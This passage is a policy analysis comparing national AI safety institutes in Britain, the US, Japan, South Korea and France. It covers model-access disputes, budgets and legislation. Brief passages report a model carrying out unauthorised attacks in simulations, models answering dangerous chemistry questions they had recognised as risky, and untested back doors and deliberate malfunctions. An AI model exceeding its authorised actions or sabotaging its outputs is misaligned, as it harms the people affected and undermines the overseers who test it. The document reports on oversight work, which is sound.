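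Some reports linked the decision to the July accident, which involved an earlier model in the same family. But Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not mention the accident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The stated reason was that US officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official added that the developers were American and that Washington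 had treated each earlier frontier model the same way. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Mythos in April and Astra in early September, unless US agencies had examined those models first.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before the report. If the institute had not tested them by the launch, it was too late for pre-release testing.

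A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Narayan lobbied privately for a reversal.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. The gap had lasted nearly six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models.

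#### What Britain got back

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the change most precisely. American developers could again give the British government early access to their models without going against the Trump administration's wishes. The administration withdrew its objection but did not promise Britain any models, and the companies remained free to refuse.

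Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph as saying the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had kept from the public over safety concerns. But Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. Access to a Google model is therefore weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing, and the reports of the reversal do not show whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

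These reports also don't mention a written agreement or a limit on how long US agencies may take if they test first. British testers could receive a model "before release" but have only a few days to test it.

Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, quotes Narayan as "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

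### Should Britain compel companies?

In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak argued that the government had to understand AI before it could write laws for it. This was a good reason to wait then, but it is weaker now that the institute has tested dozens of models and knows what access it needs.

Supporters of voluntary testing can also argue that it is faster and more candid. A company that does not fear a penalty can share an unfinished model and discuss its weaknesses openly, while a formal demand may bring in lawyers and lead the company to provide only what the law requires. The Mythos test fits this argument, as does Davies's account of companies working with his team to fix problems. But companies also get free expert testing and some public credit, so they might cooperate just as well if the government held a legal power in reserve.

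The main worry about voluntary access is that an institute that needs a company's next model may hesitate to criticise its last one. The institute's published work gives some reason for confidence. On 28 September 2026, during the access dispute, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had also named Mythos 5 in its account of the July accident. But readers cannot tell from published criticism what the institute chose to leave out, and a company that dislikes a report can decline the next test without giving a reason. Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the arrangement he created lets them decide whether the government can test their unreleased models.

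A British law could require any company selling a frontier model in Britain to submit it for testing first, and punish refusal, much as the EU AI Office can demand access under the EU's AI Act. Such a law would protect Britain better against a reluctant company than against the US government. If Washington banned the export of a model, the company would have to break American law to obey the British one, and might prefer to keep the model out of Britain. The September request was not a formal ban, however, so a British law might have given the companies a reason to resist it.

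In his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. He concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. The comparison also supports the case for compulsory testing, because the factory inspectors, unlike the UK institute, had a law to enforce.

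### Where British legislation stands

After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers promised an AI bill that would focus on the most powerful models. The bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. It had not become law by early 2026. In May, Narayan told the House of Commons that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. Such regulation applies to the people and businesses that use AI in areas such as medicine or finance, and gives the institute no right to see a model before release.

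In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Jones, the bill would ban work on superintelligence in Britain and require ministers to monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and a ban on development in Britain would not by itself give the institute access to models built in California.

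The government's tone changed in October, when Narayan said in his speech that it would "legislate wherever necessary". *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring stronger legal protections. The Telegraph expected Narayan to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. He had a request for developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

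## The United States: a small centre inside a standards agency

The US centre is much smaller than the UK institute. Yet most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government should find it easier than any other to test their models. In September 2026 the government could hold up Britain's tests by asking two companies to wait. The Commerce Department announced the centre in the week of the Bletchley Park summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards.

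### A creation of the executive

The department created the institute at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Congress passed no law for it. Biden had just signed a broad executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

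The institute outlived that order, so it was less fragile than its legal basis suggests. But that basis also let Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rename it and change its mission in June 2025 without Congress's approval.

### What NIST offered and what it cost

*Super intelligence*, NIST's topic page on AI, describes the agency's work as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help with putting them into practice. NIST does not regulate AI companies. A unit that tests models fits easily into such an agency, and its methods can feed into the voluntary standards that NIST develops with industry. The UK institute is not part of a standards agency. NIST's scientific reputation also helps in dealing with companies. In a June letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Budd (2026) called NIST's experts a trusted resource for America's AI innovators.

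The main disadvantage is in hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* explains that federal rules make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit technical staff quickly. AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also hold shares in private companies, which complicates government employment. Britain faced the same problems but relaxed its hiring and pay rules for its institute.

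The Federation proposed avoiding the rules by setting up a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for the government under a long-term agreement. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is one example. These laboratories can recruit as private employers do. Even a small prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, more than the US centre receives. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

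NIST also depends on Congress for money every year, and Congress is often late. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but Trump did not sign the Commerce Department's budget until 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). A version of the 2027 bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated 12 November, six weeks into that fiscal year, was still a draft for the committee's own use. The UK institute has a four-year allocation, which makes it easier to plan research and promise people jobs.

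### Two renamings

In March 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its aims as reducing the risks of AI models and helping people tell synthetic content from real. It also worked with allied governments. After Trump took office its position became uncertain, and it did not take part in the Paris AI summit in early 2025. In late May a draft press release listed largely the same responsibilities for it under a new name, the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

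Within days, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". He said that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary.

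The second renaming followed a presidential order. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. NIST had changed its topic page by 30 September 2026, and the centre had its current name by late October. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations, had already dropped "Safety" from its name in May. The National (2026) reports that the consortium now concentrates on innovation and adoption, though its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

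The official mission texts show that the second renaming changed almost nothing else. Curran quotes three of the tasks from June 2025: looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, coordinating testing with other agencies, and representing US interests abroad. All three reappear nearly word for word in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI", and the centre now works on international standards with "NIST staff" instead of one named NIST laboratory.

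The larger change came between 2024 and 2025.

| Area | Institute in 2024 | Centre's mission in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Safety evaluations agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks | Risks from models; telling synthetic content from real | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Other countries | Cooperation with allies | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of standards |

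Testing for national security risks therefore continued under all three names. The centre's mission no longer includes work on synthetic content, and defending American companies against foreign rules has replaced cooperation with allies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that people had expected the centre to turn from safety to accelerating AI, but that it kept testing models.

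### Agreements and published evaluations

The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The institute used this access in 2024 for its joint tests with Britain. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company.

In May 2026 the centre announced further agreements, which support testing in classified environments. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers do not have to break the safeguards first.

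Experts from other parts of government can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre set up before it was renamed. NIST lists members from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. This partly makes up for the centre's small size, because it can borrow experts on nuclear or biological weapons whom it probably could not afford to hire.

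The centre's best-known publications are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported shortcomings and security risks in models from DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Budd praised this work because it publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about unsafe products.

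GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The centre can test it without the developer's permission, and an unfavourable report does not put the centre's access to American models at risk. The evaluations of Chinese models are useful, but they are weak evidence that the centre would publish an unwelcome result about an American partner.

The centre also develops tests with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds data and evaluations for AI developers, published DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement the two had announced in February 2025. The centre chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could be used either for legitimate work or to cause harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally about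 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The project shows how a small centre can get more done through a partner, although the first benchmark took 20 months and the partner also sells services to the industry.

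### Money, staff and directors

Congress gave the centre "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, so the $10 million usually cited is a maximum. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 (via ABC News) that OpenAI and others have asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre's current headcount is unclear. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures. If it spent as much per employee as the UK institute does, $10 million would pay for about 23 people. This estimate is rough, because the UK institute's budget also covers research grants, and the US centre can draw on staff from elsewhere in NIST and from other agencies.

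It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. The Associated Press says he was fired. Mitchell says the plan for who would lead the centre changed, and withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre altogether.

Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that nobody gave a reason. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became the centre's acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). He still held both posts in November. Raman is a former dean of engineering, so he is technically qualified to lead the centre, but he also has to run the whole of NIST.

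### The bills to make it permanent

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in each year's budget.

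Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, Roll Call reports. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress. With $20 million, the centre would have less than a quarter of the UK institute's annual budget, while $100 million would give it slightly more than the UK institute has.

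In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have their own bill, S. 3952, which would establish the centre in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Neither bill had become law by early October. Each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

By then Cantwell wanted to go further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her October proposal, under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and breaking the rules could bring civil or criminal penalties. The proposal would give American testing the legal force that both the UK institute and the US centre lack. But Cantwell has not yet drafted a bill, and she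 is not involved in the separate AI legislation that Senate majority leader John Thune is preparing.

Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft bill that would combine a permanent centre with limits on state AI laws. Members of both parties support the centre, but the dispute over state laws could delay a bill that includes both measures.

### The executive order of June 2026

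On 2 June 2026, while Congress was debating the centre's future, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the central part of frontier testing to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a three-step process.

The agencies first develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developers and the government choose those partners together.

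Thirty days would be enough for the UK institute's most intensive level of testing, which takes several weeks. But thirty days is the maximum, and a developer can decline to take part. The order also bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

| Agency | Role under the 2026 arrangements |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the classified tests; its director decides which models they cover |
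| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the voluntary framework |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps design both; works on the defence of civilian systems |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | The other agencies must consult it |
| NIST | The other agencies must consult it; the US centre leads unclassified evaluations |

The centre therefore keeps its agreements with developers and its work on biology and chemistry, but it has lost the lead on cyber capabilities, the risk that most concerned the government in 2026. Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows far more than NIST about attacking and defending networks. The reason for only consulting NIST on the framework is less clear, since NIST already had testing agreements with the companies.

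The order set a 1 August deadline for the tests and the framework, but the government has not published the framework's terms. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the arrangement could miss important models if a major developer refused, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

How voluntary the arrangement is remains disputed. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two developers had previously chosen the users themselves. The White House insisted that participation was voluntary. The order gives officials no power to punish a refusal, but they had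 restricted exports of two Anthropic models weeks earlier, and a developer would have had that in mind.

### The halt in public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

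Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible". He accepted the NSA's role and the need to protect sensitive information, but argued that open results help American researchers and companies, and that the centre had given the public a way to judge Chinese models. By August, more members of Congress were asking about the missing reports.

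The halt was not complete, since the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 must date from after 16 June, when Z.ai released the model. The officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the pause may have eased for a time. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Some secrecy is justified, but not every result needs to be secret. The UK institute withholds sensitive details and still published how far Mythos got in its simulated attacks.

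### Closer to the White House

The same Associated Press report said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a new body for coordinating federal AI policy. Trump had announced the force on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

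Some people see the new reporting line as an opportunity. The centre is several levels down in the Commerce Department, has a small budget and lost the lead on cyber testing to agencies with more political influence. Direct contact with the president's staff could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Britain's experience lends this view some support, since its institute has had the prime minister's attention from the start and has kept its funding.

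Critics fear that White House staff could change or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But if the reports about June are right, administration officials have already stopped the centre from publishing, while the extra money and influence are still only hoped for. An informal arrangement also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the president's staff see results early or can object to them.

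On present evidence the critics have the better case, but both sides could turn out to be right, because the centre might gain influence within government while becoming less useful to everyone else. The UK institute's critical report on GPT-6 Astra shows that a body close to political leaders can still publish independent findings. But it had a large staff and an established practice of publishing. The US centre has no permanent director who could resist pressure, and no statute that protects its right to publish.

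The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) extends the criticism to the whole administration, arguing that agency cuts and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects specifically to the June order, under which the NSA helps write the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order also sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

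The Federation suggests that federally funded laboratories with security clearance check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These laboratories do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, and many of the candidates already work for the Defense Department. They would therefore guard better against technical error than against political pressure. The Federation also suggests that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would give the agency a public role in a process that is now largely secret.

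## Japan, South Korea and France: institutes assembled from existing agencies

The US centre is small, but the Commerce Department gave it testing agreements of its own. Japan, South Korea and France relied more heavily on existing agencies, giving them a new name and a coordinating role and hiring few new specialists. The agencies keep their own staff and budgets, while the institute brings their work together and represents the country abroad.

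| | Japan | South Korea | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Home | Secretariat inside an IT agency | Unit of a public research laboratory | Four existing bodies |
| Direction | Twelve ministries and agencies | Science ministry | A security secretariat and an enterprise directorate |
| Legal footing | Government decision | AI framework law | No legal personality |

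Of the three countries, South Korea fits the definition least well, because its institute belongs to a single laboratory and has its own director. France fits it best because it created no new organisation.

### Japan's secretariat and its guides

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) describes it as a national institute for evaluating, testing and improving the safety of AI systems, but the institute did little testing in its first two years.

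The Japanese institute's July 2026 overview (J-AISI, 2026) lists 12 participating ministries and agencies, including those for defence, health and agriculture. Five technical organisations also take part: the IPA, the research institute RIKEN, and national institutes for informatics, communications technology and industrial science. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency share oversight of the secretariat. A council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, assesses its projects. Murakami is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

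Most of the institute's publications are guides. One lists what developers should check when evaluating an AI system, and another explains how to plan a red-teaming exercise. Others cover data quality, AI incident response, and the job of a chief AI officer. The institute has also compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with their American counterpart and advised on turning an international standard for AI management into a Japanese one. Its working group on business use has subgroups for healthcare and robotics.

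These guides are useful to a hospital or a robot maker, which needs a checklist more than a report on how well a frontier model attacks computer networks. They also suit an institute that, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* points out, issues no fines or approvals. But a team can write such guides without ever having handled an unreleased model.

### The Japanese government's own verdict

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in a draft plan for strengthening the country's AI safety institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), that the institute did not have the people or equipment to build its own evaluation tools or to evaluate models itself. It added that the institute had not checked models for back doors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions.

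Japan's national research institutes had expertise in AI safety, but the AI safety institute did not direct them and mostly used what they had already produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the AI safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The institute also paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, and published the tool as its own. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies, and blamed a shortage of staff and money.

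The Cabinet Office was arguing for a bigger institute and a formal share in overseeing it, so it had a reason to emphasize the institute's weaknesses. Still, its account matches the institute's list of publications.

The institute had a small staff and budget. Its 31 staff included people who also held posts at the IPA, RIKEN or elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's comparison with other countries lists the institute's budget as 380 million yen, from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. That is £1.9 million at the comparison's exchange rate of about 200 yen to the pound. The comparison also lists the US centre at around 30 people, though that figure dates from 2024.

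### The plan to reach British size

On 19 December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to use the UK institute as its benchmark. It wanted Japan's institute to have 60 staff as a first step, secondments from every ministry, and freedom to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. It also wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to test their frontier models before launch. The same day the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told two ministers to aim for 200 people, "on a par with Britain". The government's draft AI plan that month also provided for doubling the Japanese institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*.

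The money came quickly. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside 8.8 billion yen, or about £44 million, which is 23 times the earlier figure. It covers four kinds of work:

- methods for checking the safety of output in Japanese
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which the industrial science institute will carry out
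- studies for testing frontier models, agents and robots before release, including preparations for a dedicated test facility

This brings Japan closer to the UK institute's £66 million, but only for one year. Supplementary budgets are one-off, and the party committee had asked for stable annual grants because the institute lacked them. The money comes to about £1.4 million for each of the institute's 31 people, more than four times the UK institute's budget per employee. They could not spend that much themselves, so a large part will presumably go to contractors and partner institutes, as the institute already worked through them.

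Staffing the Japanese institute will take longer. Under the Cabinet Office's timetable, it is due to have 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but there is no date for reaching the prime minister's figure of 200. Ministries are to lend it officials for one or two years each while it recruits researchers.

| Planned work of the seconded officials | Posts |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, data quality, certification | 5 |
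| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Running the organisation | 3 |
| Liaison with institutes abroad | 1 |
| Surveying how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

Secondees can connect the institute to the ministries that will have to act on its advice. They are less likely to know how to draw out a frontier model's full capabilities, and they will leave just as they are learning how. Staff at the British institute often move on quickly too, but many of them come from the companies that build the models.

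Under the plan, the institute would first build a place to test models, then test whether they help people make chemical or biological weapons, among other misuses. It would also use Japan's security clearance system to handle sensitive information. If the government follows the plan, Japan will have moved from an institute assembled from existing agencies towards one like Britain's, about five years after Britain.

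### Japan's law and its access to models

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, more than a year after the institute opened. The law favours voluntary action by companies over binding rules, and the institute's role under it is technical. Article 16 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes or discrimination in hiring, and the Cabinet Office wants the institute to support those investigations.

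The government adopted a basic plan under the law in December 2025 and drafted a revision in June 2026. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government was responding to the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and it promised in the draft to cooperate more closely with AI developers and foreign agencies.

The Japanese institute had already begun cooperating with developers. On 29 October 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi, his company signed a memorandum with the institute. They agreed to share information on evaluating models, develop tests and tools, and exchange views on where the technology was going. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum does not include early access to models. Less than six months later, Anthropic gave Mythos to the UK institute for testing, but not to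 the Japanese one.

A signed memorandum is therefore a poor measure of access. The missing test facility may partly explain this, since a developer takes on some risk and gains little by giving a team access to a dangerous model it cannot yet test. The Cabinet Office's plan includes testing new products from companies that have signed memoranda, but only as future work.

In autumn 2026, amid a surge in cyberattacks, the Japanese government planned to make a narrower request, asking US AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities, as iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports. The request is sensible for Japan, which could benefit without a large testing team. A model like Mythos can find flaws in software that Japanese banks and power companies use, and the sooner they hear of a flaw, the sooner they can repair it. But the government couldn't learn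 from a list of flaws what the next model could do, and it would have to trust the companies to pass on everything that mattered.

### South Korea's institute and its statute

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory. Since January 2026 the institute has had a statutory basis in the country's AI framework law, unlike the UK institute and the US centre. A Korean president who lost interest in the institute would have to deal with that law as well as with ETRI.

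The law also gives the institute's technical work a legal purpose. It uses a threshold of 10^26 cumulative training calculations to identify which developers have certain transparency duties. Park (박, 2026) reports in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* that no model yet had to comply in June 2026. Only the developer knows for certain how much computing went into a model, so Park considers cooperation with the global companies essential for checking who has exceeded the threshold. South Korea therefore has a stronger legal basis than Britain but still relies on information from foreign companies.

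South Korea's institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the country was the fourth to form such a partnership with the company, after the United States, Britain and Japan. The terms are more modest than the word "alliance" suggests. The two sides will share methods and benchmarks for high-risk areas, and exchange technical information to help develop tests that reflect Korean language and society. This would help the institute learn how to test models even if OpenAI never gave it access to an unreleased one.

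A day later the science ministry signed its own agreement with Anthropic. Park's *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결* (2026) describes plans to study how AI changes cyberattack and defence, to assess the risk of misuse in Korean, and to red-team autonomous agents. Red-teaming goes further than exchanging methods because it requires a system to attack, although a product already on sale would be enough. It is a little odd that the institute signed with OpenAI and the ministry with Anthropic, but the ministry seems to be in charge of both relationships, since its talks with OpenAI had prepared the institute's agreement.

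The Korean institute does some technical work of its own. On 8 and 9 October 2026 it held its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute, with 30 participants. According to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on multimodal red-teaming, or attacking a model with images or sound as well as text. The presentation suggests that the Korean team had its own methods, but it is thin evidence of how good the tests are.

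### France's institute without an organisation

France launched INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, by staff at Inria, the national computer science institute, explains that INESIA has no legal personality and that the government created no new entity. The Inria staff had already worked with the other members for more than a year, and the new name gave the members a common strategy and France a place among the AI safety institutes.

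INESIA has four members: Inria; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; LNE, the national testing laboratory; and PEReN, a group of digital regulation experts at the finance ministry. It is directed by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which promotes French business.

One member, LNE, reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in over 15 years, covering language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). No other institute in this group started with such a record. But much of that work must have been on narrower systems built for known tasks, where the tester can define a correct result in advance. A frontier model's dangerous abilities are harder to test because nobody has a full list of them.

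LNE lists evaluating reliability and performance as one of INESIA's three missions. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, a committee of ministers, presents the institute as a way to create trust in AI. Investment remains the priority of the wider strategy, and the government has put €360 million into AI research centres.

Individual members have done much of the visible work since then. ANSSI, for instance, led a study of the cyber risks of AI with INESIA's three other members, as well as the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency, and 19 countries co-signed it. ANSSI then based a crisis exercise on the study, in which AI developers and security specialists practised responding to a cyberattack on an AI system (ANSSI, 2025). The exercise was about protecting AI systems, whereas the UK institute's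 best-known cyber tests measure how well a model can carry out attacks.

In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The money comes through France 2030, a national investment plan that also supports INESIA. The programme should give France better evaluation methods, though research and model launches follow different timetables.

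ANSSI has more requests than it can easily handle. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that in August the agency looked for an outside contractor to give a second opinion on how it planned to carry out future AI evaluations. Asking for criticism before running the tests is good practice, but it also suggests that ANSSI, one of INESIA's most important members, had not settled on a method 19 months after the institute's launch.

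### France and Mistral

France has a domestic developer, Mistral, that competes with American companies in at least some areas, which Japan and South Korea would also like to have. In late 2026 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its most advanced model. *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026) describes the model as especially good at coding, and as a way for France to find and repair software flaws with less help from American or Chinese technology. At about the same time, Japan was trying to get US companies to help it find and repair such flaws.

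Open weights also let INESIA's members test this model without asking Mistral, and no foreign government can stop them. They do not have that freedom with Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in closed American models, as they did with Mythos, testing Mistral's models will give France little warning.

The government is also one of Mistral's customers. In June, the public research body CEA renewed its agreement with the company for a system that serves its 22,000 staff (CEA, 2026). *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the government that month barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model, to protect sensitive data. A bad result for Mistral would therefore embarrass a government that depends on French AI and has promoted it as a matter of sovereignty. One of the two offices directing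 INESIA exists to help French companies grow.

There is no sign that anyone has softened a finding. Open weights offer some protection against that, because independent researchers can repeat the tests. EU law offers more, because the EU AI Office, not the French government, has the power to enforce its rules for the most capable models. Even so, an institute without a legal existence has no independence from the ministry that promotes the national champion. A country that wants its institute to test that company would do better to give the institute some independence from the ministry.

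### Is it a good way to start?

The clearest advantage of using existing agencies is speed. Japan set up its institute about two months after the order to create it, and France could start without passing a law or hiring a team. Both had someone to send to international meetings, and the guides began to appear soon afterwards. This approach commits little money and is a reasonable first step for a government that doubts whether it needs its own frontier tests.

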